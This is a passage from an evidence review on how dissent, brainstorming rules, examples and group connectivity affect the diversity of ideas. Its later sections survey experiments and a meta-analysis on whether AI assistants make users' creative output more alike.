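The evidence that dissent helps even when it is wrong is weaker than the percentages suggest. The difference between 7 and 26 per cent was only just statistically significant. In the original hidden-profile study of 1985, Stasser and Titus found no benefit from disagreement. Their divided groups solved the problem 12 per cent of the time and their unanimous groups 24 per cent, although Schulz-Hardt and colleagues note that the attempt to create opposing factions had worked poorly. Klocke (2007) found that disagreement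 improved decisions only in groups that hadn't been trained against biased discussion. Disagreement also led members to bring up more information favouring their own preference, though they evaluated information more fairly.

Disagreement can also bring out different perspectives without helping a group combine them. In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues compared four conditions, each with twelve groups of four students. Dissent led groups to distinguish more perspectives on a problem, but they needed a step-by-step recap of the discussion to connect them.

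Success in the hiring experiment, as in the recall task, would make people more alike. The results are therefore relevant to collective diversity mainly because they show that disagreement can lead people to discuss options they had neglected.

### A say in the decision

New ideas have little effect if the people who have them can't act on them. In *Minority dissent and team innovation* (2001), De Dreu and West studied self-managed work teams and, separately, cross-functional teams, which bring together people from different departments. In both studies, teams with more minority dissent introduced more innovations, but only if their members took a large part in decisions.

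De Dreu and West's explanation is that dissent stimulates creative thought, and participation turns the resulting ideas into innovations. If Dev's insistence on lockers leads Amara to think of longer opening hours, she needs a meeting where she can propose them. If the head librarian decides everything alone, Amara's colleagues may never hear her idea.

These were studies of existing teams, so they can't establish that dissent caused the innovation. Teams that try new things may have more to disagree about. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that people rated the dissent in their teams from memory. Someone who believes that open argument leads to good results may remember more argument in a team that did well.

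Theoretical work also supports letting contrarians make decisions, not just comment on them. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, describes work on "rotating dictatorship", in which randomly chosen members decide for the whole group. Majority voting does little to correct a group's faith in options that look promising but perform poorly. Contrarians can help the group abandon such options, even when the contrarians themselves are wrong. But the contrarians in this work were hypothetical, and the benefit comes from finding out which options fail, not from thinking more widely.

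### Permission to criticise

Brainstorming groups traditionally ban criticism, on the theory that people withhold odd ideas if they fear a bad reaction. *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, 2004) tested this rule with 260 women at Berkeley and 195 students, mostly women, in Paris. Groups of five had twenty minutes to think of ways to reduce traffic congestion in their area. Four people talked while the fifth wrote the ideas down.

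One set of groups received no further instructions. A second set heard the usual advice to produce many ideas, say whatever came to mind and not criticise. A third set heard the same advice, except that the last part told them to debate and even criticise each other's ideas. Afterwards, each person wrote down any ideas she had kept to herself or had thought of since. Each person's total is these ideas plus a quarter of the group's.

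| Instructions | Ideas per group, United States | Ideas per group, France | Total per person, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the task | 19.8 | 15.5 | 5.8 |
| Do not criticise | 23.7 | 18.3 | 6.9 |
| Debate and criticise | 24.8 | 21.0 | 7.4 |

Groups told to debate produced a quarter more ideas than uninstructed groups in the United States and a third more in France, and both differences were statistically significant. Their advantage over groups told not to criticize was much smaller. It wasn't significant for group ideas in either country, and was significant for the total per person only when the researchers combined the two samples. In France, people in the debate groups wrote slightly fewer ideas afterwards than those in either other condition, although this could easily be chance.

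Inviting criticism doesn't seem to hurt idea generation, which is surprising given how many facilitators forbid it. The evidence that it helps more than ordinary brainstorming is modest. Nemeth and colleagues compared instructions and counted ideas, but they didn't report how much criticism each group voiced or how much the ideas differed. They suggest that permission to do something impolite may itself be liberating, in which case the extra ideas might have little to do with disagreement.

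Nemeth and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people working separately produced more ideas, and more creative ones, than people working in groups, even after researchers removed duplicates. So even when debate helps a group, its members may have done better working separately.

Criticism can also backfire. In *Cooperative Criticism*, Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta ran 100 group brainstorming sessions with people who had a stake in a contested redevelopment near Boston, where the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to expand. They encouraged criticism in half of the sessions and discouraged it in the rest. Half of the groups learned that the planning committee would see all their ideas, which made their sessions cooperative. The other groups had to choose one idea to put ahead of the rest, so members' ideas competed.

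Walsh reports in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* that encouraging cooperative groups to criticise led to 16 per cent more ideas, which outside judges rated 17 per cent more creative. In competitive groups, the same encouragement led to 16 per cent fewer ideas, rated 23 per cent less creative.

People in the competitive groups might simply have criticised one another more harshly. To check this, the researchers ran a laboratory negotiation in which every participant played a union member and heard the same remark, "That idea doesn't make any sense." According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Improve Creative Brainstorming With Constructive Criticism*, participants who heard it from a fellow union member took it as constructive and were more creative afterwards, while those who heard it from management took it as destructive and were less creative.

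### What dissent costs

People often treat dissenters badly. Nemeth sometimes plants a confederate in her classes to argue the opposite side of an issue. According to The Waiter's Pad (2018), a blog, her well-behaved students soon hint, and then say, that this person is stupid or immoral. A dissenter who expects such treatment may keep quiet, and so not widen anyone's thinking.

Disagreement over ideas can also turn into dislike. Nemeth and colleagues cite a study by Jehn and Mannix, who followed teams over time and found that the high-performing ones had little personal conflict, high trust and norms of open discussion. Disagreement looks less helpful in studies of ordinary teams than in laboratory experiments. In 2003, De Dreu and Weingart combined the results of many studies and found that teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse, as did teams with more personal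 conflict. De Wit, Greer and Jehn analysed 116 studies in 2012 and found that the link between task disagreement and performance was more favourable where such disagreement was less closely tied to personal conflict.

These reviews are mostly about performance, not the variety of people's ideas, and badly run teams may well argue because they are performing badly. But the reviews weaken any general claim that more disagreement makes teams better. Even the successful groups in the hiring experiment needed much more time, which a committee with twenty decisions to make might not have.

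### Does any differing view help?

Nemeth's best-known claim is that dissent helps even when the dissenter is wrong. The hidden-figures and hiring experiments both support this, but they don't show that any source of different views would help. A dissenter might still need to be sincere, persistent, or on the same side as her listeners.

Several results count against the broader conclusion that a different view is enough. The devil's advocate worked less well than the authentic dissenter, even though participants read exactly the same arguments. In the recall experiments, a dissenter who switched categories helped less reliably than one who didn't. The effect of the remark about an idea that made no sense depended on who made it. In each case, the content was the same or similarly unusual, but the benefit depended on what people believed about its source or on how that source behaved over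 time.

It also helped a great deal when the dissenter was right. In the hiring experiment, groups with a correct dissenter succeeded more than twice as often as groups in which everyone was wrong. A source that differs from the majority because it is worse informed might stimulate extra thought, but its poorer information would be a serious drawback.

Other results suggest that the requirements are fairly modest. In the first recall experiment, brief reports about a dissenter improved participants' memory even though they never heard from the dissenter. The hiring groups needed only members who preferred different candidates, not a minority. In both cases, people believed that someone had looked at the same problem and sincerely come to a different view. People could perhaps believe that of a stranger on a screen, but whether they could believe it of an AI assistant is a separate question.

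Dissent also helps in more than one way, and some of these ways need a group. A dissenter can prompt a person to re-examine a problem. She can delay a decision, so that neglected facts come out, as in the hiring experiment. She can also break a majority's unanimity, which makes it easier for others to say what they already think, as Nemeth said in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. Only the first of these could help someone who reads a different view alone.

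The table lists the conditions from this research and how well the evidence supports each one.

| Condition | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The dissenter speaks for herself, not in an assigned role | Two experiments by Nemeth and colleagues; German studies of biased information seeking | Moderate that authentic dissent works better; weak that a devil's advocate is useless |
| The dissenter persists | Blue-slide and recall experiments | Good for persuasion; limited for wider thinking |
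| Listeners have no position to defend | Smith's comparison of discussed and undiscussed topics | Suggestive |
| Members have a say in decisions | De Dreu and West's two studies of work teams | Limited, because the studies are correlational |
| People feel free to criticise | Debate instructions in two countries | Moderate compared with no instructions; weak compared with ordinary brainstorming |
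| Critic and listener are on the same side | Curhan, Labuzova and Mehta's field and laboratory studies | Moderate, from one research team |
| The dissenter is in a minority | Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' hiring experiment | Apparently unnecessary for group decisions; unsettled for individual thinking |
| The dissenter is right | Hidden-figures and hiring experiments | Unnecessary for some benefit, but a large advantage in group decisions |

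## Do differing ideas help when nobody disagrees?

A person who asks an AI assistant how to bring more people into the library usually gets suggestions rather than objections. The closest human parallel may therefore be brainstorming, in which people hear one another's ideas without criticizing them. A dissenter can make people re-examine a view they already hold, while a suggestion helps mostly by bringing something new to mind.

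Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, predicted in 1957 that people would think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone (Rietzschel, 2005, *From Quantity to Quality*). The research that Nemeth and colleagues cite on people working separately contradicts him. But people in a talking group also have to wait their turn and may worry about being judged, so comparing them with people who work alone can't isolate the effect of hearing other people's ideas. In experiments on idea exposure, each person works alone and sees ideas that the experimenters have chosen.

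### How one idea brings up another

The main theory in this research is search for ideas in associative memory (SIAM), which Nijstad and Stroebe (2006) set out in *How the group affects the mind*. It describes idea generation as a repeated search with two stages. A person first activates some relevant knowledge, then combines or develops it into ideas. When attempts keep failing, she gives up on that area of memory and looks for another.

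Suppose Amara has thought of a chess night. Games and evenings out are now active in her memory, so she quickly thinks of a quiz and a board-game club. Once she runs out of these, finding a different kind of idea takes longer. If she then reads Dev's suggestion of lockers, it may remind her how hard the library is to reach after work and lead her to a new category of ideas, such as longer opening hours.

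But if she reads about a quiz night instead, she may keep thinking about events and never get to opening hours. Memory researchers have found a similar effect when people try to recall a list of words. If the experimenter gives them some of the words as hints, they often remember fewer of the rest. In Nemeth's first recall experiment, by contrast, people who learned of a persistent dissenter remembered more, even from categories that nobody had mentioned. Seeing an item may therefore affect memory differently from learning that somebody disagrees.

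### Wide and narrow sets of ideas

Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2002) tested this theory most directly in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups*. Participants generated ideas while seeing other people's, which came from either a wide range of categories or only a few. Compared with a control group, people who saw the wide range produced more diverse ideas. Those who saw many ideas from a few categories produced more ideas in each category. Exposure helped in general because people took less time to move to a new category.

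Participants who saw the ideas sorted by category grouped their own ideas more than those who saw them in random order. So people seem to pick up both the range and the arrangement of the ideas they read.

In *Cognitive and social comparison processes in brainstorming*, Dugosh and Paulus (2005) showed 160 participants either many or few ideas, which were either common or unique. They did not vary how many categories the ideas covered. People generated more ideas of their own after seeing many ideas than few, and more after seeing common ideas than unique ones. Perhaps an ordinary suggestion connects with more of what a person already knows. However, this result concerns the number of ideas, and a person can produce many ideas without leaving familiar categories.

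Dugosh and Paulus also found that seeing many ideas helped more when the instructions encouraged people to compare themselves with others. Part of the benefit may therefore come from trying to keep up with others rather than from memory. Participants who remembered more of the ideas they had seen also generated more of their own, so a list of ideas may help little if people only skim it.

Siangliulue, Arnold and colleagues' later paper, *Toward Collaborative Ideation at Scale* (2015), compared the effects of seeing diverse examples and seeing none. People online had four minutes to write birthday messages for Mary, a firefighter turning 50. Most of them saw three example messages throughout. The researchers measured the variety of each set of examples using a map built from thousands of judgments about which messages were alike. They analysed 127 participants, who each chose up to five of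 their best messages.

People who saw more varied examples wrote more varied messages and copied the examples less. On a standardised scale, the similarity of a message to its nearest example was 0.41 among people who saw the most diverse sets and 0.68 among those who saw the least diverse. But neither group's messages differed significantly in variety from those of people who saw no examples.

The main result also needs some caution because the published statistics are inconsistent. Siangliulue and colleagues report a probability of 0.028 that a result this large would arise by chance, but the *F* statistic printed beside it, 2.26, implies about 0.14. The numbers would agree if 2.26 were a *t* statistic, so the *F* may be a misprint.

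### Ideas at the wrong moment

One long-standing theory holds that creativity comes from joining remote ideas. If so, it might help most to show people ideas as far as possible from their own. The theory's standard example is a physicist who wrote facts on slips of paper, put them in a fishbowl and regularly drew out pairs to see whether they made a useful combination.

SIAM implies that distant ideas should help people who are stuck but distract people who are working productively. Chan, Siangliulue and colleagues (2017), in *Semantically Far Inspirations Considered Harmful?*, compared the two theories with 245 people inventing themed weddings. Participants signalled when they were stuck. Depending on the condition, they saw ideas close to their last one, ideas distant from it, a mixture that depended on whether they were stuck, or no ideas. For example, someone who had just proposed a football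 wedding might see the close theme "fourth of July" or the distant theme "toga".

People who always received distant ideas worked more slowly than people who received none, and developed each line of thought less. Their ideas were not significantly more diverse or novel, and if anything slightly less novel. People who received distant ideas while working productively were also more likely to get stuck than those who received near ones.

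A wide list could still help despite this result. Chan and colleagues chose three similar ideas for each set, so they tested the effect of distance from a person's own thinking, not of variety among the ideas. The result also suggests that timing matters. A resident working out the details of a chess night may gain more from finishing that plan than from reading about lockers.

### Fixation on examples

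Examples can also hold people back, an effect psychologists call fixation. In 1991 Jansson and Smith asked engineering students and professional designers to design products such as a spill-proof disposable cup. Those who had seen an example tended to copy its features, including unsuitable ones, even when the instructions explicitly ruled a feature out. They also tended to copy omissions, such as the lack of an overflow device in an example measuring cup for blind people.

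Perhaps the designers copied because good solutions were hard to find. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task*, Steven Smith, Ward and Schumacher (1993) therefore used tasks with no right answer. (A different Smith wrote the dissertation on minority influence.) In their first experiment, 94 students invented toys and creatures for an imaginary planet, with twenty minutes for each task. Half first studied three examples for 90 seconds. The example creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail.

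Students in both groups drew about three creatures each, so the examples didn't reduce the number of ideas. But students who had seen the examples gave 37 per cent of their creatures a tail, compared with 15 per cent in the control group. They gave antennae to 17 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. Four-legged creatures were only slightly more common, and that difference could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, a 23-minute delay between the examples and the task did not significantly weaken the effect.

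Students might have assumed that the experimenters wanted something like the examples. In a third experiment, with 80 students, Smith and colleagues told one group that such examples restrict creativity and asked for creatures as different from them as possible. On average, each of the three features appeared in 33 per cent of this group's creatures. The figure was 16 per cent for students who saw no examples, 25 per cent for those who saw them without further instructions, and 44 per cent for those asked to produce similar ideas. With only twenty students in each group, the difference between 25 and 33 per cent was not significant, but asking students to be different clearly didn't remove the effect of the examples. Telling people to treat an assistant's suggestions only as a starting point may not help much either.

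*Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011) reports that Kohn and Smith (2011) also found fixation in brainstorming. Students spent twenty minutes listing ways to improve their university. In one experiment, a partner who secretly worked for the researchers sent each student between one and twenty typical ideas from the most common categories, such as food and transport. The more of these ideas students saw, the fewer categories they explored and the less novel their own ideas were. The total number of ideas hardly changed, because students listed more ideas in each category they did consider.

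A five-minute break spent on something unrelated helped students who had seen typical ideas in the first half of the session. In the second half, they produced 86 per cent more ideas and explored 57 per cent more categories than those who had no break. The break made no difference to students who hadn't seen the typical ideas, so it seems to have weakened the influence of those ideas, not just rested people. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* likewise reports that relaxation or an unrelated task during a break reduced the harm from seeing other people's ideas.

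These results conflict less with those of Nijstad and colleagues than they first appear to. The example creatures shared three features by design, and Kohn and Smith's typical ideas came from a few popular categories. Both experiments therefore tested narrow sets of ideas, and Nijstad and colleagues also found that narrow sets keep people within a few categories. Fixation is a good reason to doubt that ten similar suggestions will broaden anyone's thinking, but it is weaker evidence against ten different ones.

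### Partly connected groups

These experiments end once each person has written down some ideas. In a population, people also see which ideas do well and copy them, which can narrow the range of ideas even if everyone started with different ones.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) studied this with a computer game. They put 144 students in Montpellier into groups of six and asked each player to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. A remedy combined three ingredients from an initial set of six. Each player had 72 attempts, received a score after each one and earned more money for a higher total.

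Two of the 56 possible starting combinations unlocked a new ingredient, either A1 or B1. Players could use A1 to find A2 and then A3, or B1 to find B2 and then B3. Each new ingredient allowed better scores, and the two paths were equally good. But getting beyond the third step required combining A3 with B3, so a group had to explore both paths.

In the fully connected groups, every player saw the other five players' remedies and scores after each attempt. In the partly connected groups, players worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts. After that, individual players occasionally visited another pair for three attempts.

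| Ingredients found | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partly connected groups (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Both A3 and B3 | 0 | 7 |

All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If the type of group made no difference, a gap as large as seven to none would occur in only about 1 in 200 experiments.

The fully connected groups failed because their members learned from one another so readily. When one player found A1, the others saw the higher score and usually adopted the ingredient within two attempts. Few players then went back to look for B1, which would have meant accepting lower scores for a while. These groups did better at first, but on average they stopped improving after only 35 attempts. The pairs improved more slowly, but they often followed different paths and so had something to exchange when they met.

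Separation alone was not enough. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs happened to follow the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but the less successful pairs abandoned theirs after a visit. A population therefore needs separate sources that differ, and it can still lose the benefit if people copy the leader too soon.

Derex and Boyd also built their game so that progress required combining two paths. In an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts, people searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could jump from any point to any other. Better-connected groups did better. For many everyday problems, copying a good answer quickly is sensible. Derex and Boyd add that small, isolated groups outside the laboratory may forget useful skills, a risk their game didn't include. In *Divide and conquer*, Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018)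 conclude that cultures accumulate most at intermediate levels of fragmentation.

### The same wide list for everyone

People in contact can become alike by copying what succeeds. But seeing the same ideas, even varied ones, is enough to make people alike without any scores or contact between them.

Suppose the library's four residents, working alone, each write four ideas, two in each of two categories. Together they cover eight categories: Amara writes about games and school visits, Ben about author talks and advertising, Carla about book vans and language classes, and Dev about lockers and a café.

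Now all four residents first see the same three suggestions, for longer opening hours, tools to borrow and quiet study rooms. Each resident writes one idea in each of these new categories and one in a category of their own. Each resident's range doubles from two categories to four, but any two residents now share three of their four categories, and the group covers seven categories instead of eight. Because twelve of the sixteen ideas fall in three categories, the effective number of categories drops further, from 8 to about 5.7.

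| What residents see first | Categories per person | Categories any two people share | Categories in the pool | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| The same three ideas | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Three different ideas each, with no overlap | 4 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The last row is a best case, since real suggestions would overlap. It shows that seeing suggestions does not have to narrow the pool of ideas. The loss in the second row comes from giving everyone the same list when each person has room for only a few ideas.

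The result also depends on how alike people's ideas were at the start. If all four residents had started with only games and author talks, the shared list would have widened the pool from two categories to at least four. Groups of friends or colleagues with similar training may start out this alike. A larger population usually starts out more varied because, as Deng and colleagues point out, different people know different things.

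Some experiments suggest that shared examples make people's ideas more alike. Smith and colleagues gave every student in the examples condition the same three creatures. Their percentages imply that the chance of two creatures drawn by different students both having a tail was about 2 per cent without examples and 14 per cent with them. Kohn and Smith found that groups of four students who could read one another's ideas in a chat window covered fewer categories than four students working separately. *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine* reports that adding people to a pool helps more when they haven't seen examples beforehand.

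In the first two of these experiments, though, people saw narrow examples or whatever their group wrote, rather than a deliberately wide list. Siangliulue and colleagues used varied examples, but they measured how much each person's messages differed from one another, not from other people's. Their finding therefore fits either a wider pool of ideas across people or a population in which everyone has the same broad range of ideas.

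## How much do AI assistants narrow their users' ideas?

When many people ask the same AI assistant the same question, they get something close to the shared list in the library example. Experiments find that, on average, people who use AI end up with more similar ideas than people who don't. The effect is small, and it depends on the task and on which part of the work the assistant does.

### The average effect

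In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 measurements from 19 studies. According to Dolan (2026), *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, they searched for work from 2022 to early 2026 and kept only studies that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. Many measured similarity with embeddings, and others relied on expert ratings.

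The meta-analysis found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same 19 studies, reports an effect size of *d* = 0.334, meaning the average similarity score was a third of a standard deviation higher with AI than without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical AI-assisted piece is more similar to the rest of its pool than 63 per cent of unassisted pieces are to the rest of theirs. If AI had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent.

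Most studies supplied several measurements, and results from the same study tend to resemble one another. De Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model to account for this. Without this adjustment, a study with ten measurements might count as ten studies. The effect persisted when they varied the analysis. Publication bias, which arises when studies that find no effect go unpublished, did not explain it.

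Homogenisation was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in open-ended tests of divergent thinking, such as listing uses for a paperclip. How to bring more people into a library is also a defined problem, so the overall average may understate the effect on ideas for solving it. Results also vary a good deal between experiments. One early study found a *d* of 0.47, while in a much larger experiment AI ideas widened the pool.

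In a few of the studies, people did a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work was still more alike than that of people who had never used it. De Rooij and Biskjaer treat this result as preliminary. If it holds up, people carry some of the narrowing into work they do without AI.

### Two early experiments

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people in Britain write eight-sentence adventure stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

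Evaluators rated the stories of writers with access to five AI ideas about 8 per cent higher for novelty than unassisted stories, and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which here included a story's potential as a book. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained most. But in both AI conditions, each story was closer to the average of the others. Similarity rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea available and by 0.72 points with five. The similarity scores of the unassisted stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were about a tenth of that range.

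Access to five ideas narrowed the pool almost as much as access to one. Writers who could request five asked for between two and three on average, and GPT-4 generated every idea from the same short prompt. Getting more suggestions from a single source may do little to stop different people's work from becoming similar.

*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) measured how varied each person's ideas were, as well as how varied the whole group's ideas were. The 33 participants worked on tasks such as making a stuffed toy more fun, or imagining a fog that hid everything except people's feet. Each person used ChatGPT for half of the tasks. For the other half they used Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with advice such as "Turn it upside down".

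In the early study with a *d* of 0.47, each person's ideas covered 27 per cent more categories with ChatGPT than with the cards, and differed from one another about as much. But different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT. These results follow the same pattern as the library's shared list. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT narrowed the pool by giving different people similar ideas, not by keeping each person on one type of idea.

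The experiment was small, and the difference between the pools was only just significant. It also had no group that worked without a tool, so part of the difference could be because the cards widened the range of ideas, not because ChatGPT narrowed it. The cards don't contain answers, so two people who draw the same card can still come up with different ideas.

### Who supplies the idea

In both experiments, people could get ideas from the AI. But people also bring their own ideas to an assistant and ask for help developing them. In March 2026, Dong and Yakura compared the two uses with 644 writers, about half of them native English speakers.

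Each writer produced metaphors for four experiences, such as the most boring class they had ever sat through, in the form "It feels like…" and "This is because…". One group worked without AI. In the AI ideation condition, GPT-4o offered five complete metaphors with explanations, which writers could use, change or ignore. In the AI refinement condition, writers first thought of their own metaphor, and GPT-4o then offered five explanations for it.

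The table gives the mean similarity of each metaphor to the centre of its pool, so a higher number means a narrower pool.

| Condition | Native English speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI ideation: GPT-4o offered metaphors and explanations | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI refinement: GPT-4o offered explanations only | 0.426 | 0.409 |

Both pools narrowed when GPT-4o supplied the metaphors, but they stayed about as diverse as without AI when writers supplied their own. For native speakers, the difference from writing without AI could easily be due to chance.

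These figures cover only the metaphors. When Dong and Yakura analysed metaphors and explanations together, the refinement pool was about as narrow as the ideation pool, and both were narrower than the unassisted pool. They think refinement leaves the ideas diverse but pushes people towards a common style of expression.

However, an explanation includes reasons as well as style. Two people might both compare a dull class to a delayed train, one because nobody would say when it would end and the other because everyone avoided eye contact. In this experiment, GPT-4o proposed the reasons too. A simpler reading that fits both AI conditions is that answers became more alike in whichever part GPT-4o supplied. If so, refinement protects diversity only in the parts of an idea that people work out for themselves.

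In the paper's appendix, the sample prompt for non-native speakers in the refinement condition instructs GPT-4o to suggest complete metaphors, as in the ideation condition. This may be a copying error, but if GPT-4o did receive that prompt, only the native speakers' results would be a proper test of refinement.

### Working in one's own language

The non-native speakers had 34 first languages between them, and without AI their pool was more diverse than the native speakers'. With AI-supplied metaphors, the gap between the groups shrank from 0.024 to 0.006 and was no longer significant. But the change in the gap wasn't significant either, so the experiment doesn't establish whether AI removed the non-native speakers' advantage.

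In the two AI conditions, non-native speakers could use English or their own language with GPT-4o, which translated their answers into English. Thirty-seven per cent chose their own language. Across both conditions, the mean similarity was 0.442 for native speakers, 0.427 for non-native speakers who used English and 0.421 for those who used their own language. Dong and Yakura suggest that people who think in their first language can draw on its metaphors and cultural associations before translation makes them less distinctive.

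The trend across the three groups was significant, but most of it came from the difference between native and non-native speakers. The choice of language accounts for a difference of only 0.006. Writers also chose the language themselves, and those who preferred their own may have differed from the rest in other ways. An experiment that assigned the language at random would give a better answer, and it would be worth running because the remedy is so easy to adopt.

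### What each writer gains

A separate group of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing which writers had used AI. When GPT-4o supplied the metaphors, ratings for aptness and quality of explanation rose by three to four points among both native and non-native speakers. Ratings for novelty and surprise rose by almost five points among native speakers but hardly changed among non-native speakers.

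Writers who want higher ratings therefore have a reason to let GPT-4o supply their metaphors, which narrows the pool, but this reason is stronger for some writers than for others. Native speakers would give up little by thinking of their own metaphors and taking only the explanations from GPT-4o. Those who did this gained 3.2 points for aptness and explanation, compared with 3.1 when it supplied everything, and 2.9 points for novelty and surprise, compared with 4.8. Non-native speakers as a whole gained significantly only when GPT-4o supplied the metaphors. Those who refined their own metaphors in their own language seemed to get higher ratings and a more diverse pool than writers without AI, but this group contained only a few dozen people.

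AI-supplied metaphors also improved weak answers more than strong ones. Among native speakers, ratings for novelty and surprise rose by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and by 4.5 points near the top. Among non-native speakers, they rose only in the bottom fifth. The gain in average quality therefore overstates the benefit of AI ideation for someone who needs one excellent idea from a large pool.

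### Simulated writers

If people who use AI become more alike, a model might restore the missing variety by answering in the role of many different people. Dong and Yakura wrote a short description, or persona, of each participant, with details such as age, education, first language and political orientation. They then had GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 do the same metaphor tasks in the role of each persona.

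Every simulated pool was narrower than every human pool, including the pool of writers who had received AI metaphors. The most diverse simulated pool, Claude's, was about three-quarters as diverse as that of the unassisted writers. Dong and Yakura then had the simulated non-native speakers answer in their first languages and translate, in the same proportions as the real writers. This widened all three simulated pools; GPT-4o mini's mean similarity, for example, fell from 0.70 to 0.61. But even Claude's pool, at 0.53, remained well outside the human range.

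A paragraph about a person's background evidently doesn't reproduce the variety of what that person would have written. The test was narrow, since a one-line metaphor leaves little room for a life history to show, and richer descriptions of the person might do better. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) proposes that personas could be more useful as sources of ideas for human writers than as replacements for them.

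### When AI ideas widen the pool

The most substantial evidence against homogenisation comes from *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected 3,414 ideas from 844 volunteers using a version of the Alternate Uses Task, a standard test that asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a tyre or a shoe. Participants ranked example ideas by creativity, then proposed one use of their own.

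Some sets of examples contained only human ideas, while others included a few or many ideas from ChatGPT. The human examples came from earlier participants in the same condition, so ideas passed along chains of twenty people. Ashkinaze and colleagues also varied whether they labelled the AI ideas as coming from AI.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people who saw many AI ideas produced a more diverse pool of ideas than people who saw only human ones. On a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the maximum), the difference was 0.31 when the AI ideas were labeled as AI and 0.26 when they were not. Seeing only a few AI ideas had little or no effect on diversity. The ideas' creativity scores did not differ between conditions.

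Much of the apparent conflict with other experiments comes from differences in the comparison group. In the experiments by Doshi and Hauser and by Dong and Yakura, people without AI worked alone. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, people without AI read the ideas of those before them, and their own ideas grew more alike along each chain. With many AI examples, diversity held steady or rose slightly. The researchers think the AI ideas interrupted this convergence. Ideas from people outside the chain might have done the same, but no condition tested this.

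The participants also read AI's ideas among other people's but never asked it for help. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that such passive exposure may make a pool of ideas more varied even if active use makes it less so. Their task was also open-ended, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found less homogenisation in tasks of that kind. An assistant may therefore add variety to a group whose members already copy one another, which is consistent with the finding that it reduces variety when people would otherwise have thought separately.

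Incentives can also change the effect. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, point out that participants with little at stake may accept the first suggestion to finish quickly. They ran one experiment with 200 people writing short stories and another with 400 people writing sales pitches for a digital camera. Half the participants in each experiment had to use GPT-5 mini at least once, but could otherwise use it as they liked. Within both halves, some competed for bonuses for originality and others could earn bonuses for technical quality.

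Most people with AI requested at least one complete draft, and these drafts were strikingly similar. Stories often began with "I woke up", for example. But people rarely submitted a draft unchanged. Their edits and further requests made the final texts much more diverse than the drafts, though still less diverse on most embedding measures than texts written without AI.

Among people who used AI, those rewarded for originality produced more diverse writing than those rewarded for quality. The difference was significant for the pitches but not in the smaller story experiment, and in both experiments the writing was still less diverse than that of people who wrote alone. AI users rewarded for originality still used the assistant but kept less of its text, and the technical quality of their writing was somewhat lower. A larger prize might have had a larger effect.

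The story writers had up to five minutes to plan before they could use AI, so starting with their own ideas doesn't fully protect the diversity of people's work if an assistant then drafts the text. Participants with more AI experience relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar work, so practice alone doesn't seem to teach people to avoid the problem.

### Outside the laboratory

Only a few of the studies in the meta-analysis compared essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. Dolan reports that they also found a small but significant fall in diversity.

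Sourati and colleagues review other field evidence that writing on Reddit and in scientific journals has become more uniform in style, and that college admissions essays have begun to converge on the stories that institutions favor. The essay finding is the closest of these to evidence about ideas, because the others mostly concern wording. A biologist who asks an assistant to tidy her English may sound more like her colleagues while studying something none of them has thought of.

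Before-and-after comparisons can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same years. But they cover people who choose their own assistants or use none, whereas in laboratory experiments researchers usually choose one assistant for everybody.

### The effect of AI or of one shared AI

Doshi and Hauser gave their writers GPT-4, Dong and Yakura used GPT-4o, and Jo and Raghavan used GPT-5 mini. Anderson's and Ashkinaze's teams used versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. Developers have since released much more capable models, which might narrow ideas more or less than these did. The larger limitation is that, within each experiment, everyone who had AI used essentially the same model.

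The results therefore can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of many people using the same AI. In an abstract that Neuroscience News quotes, the psychologist Yoed Kenett and the computer scientist Emily Wenger point out that the narrowing could come from the particular model people used or from so many people sharing it.

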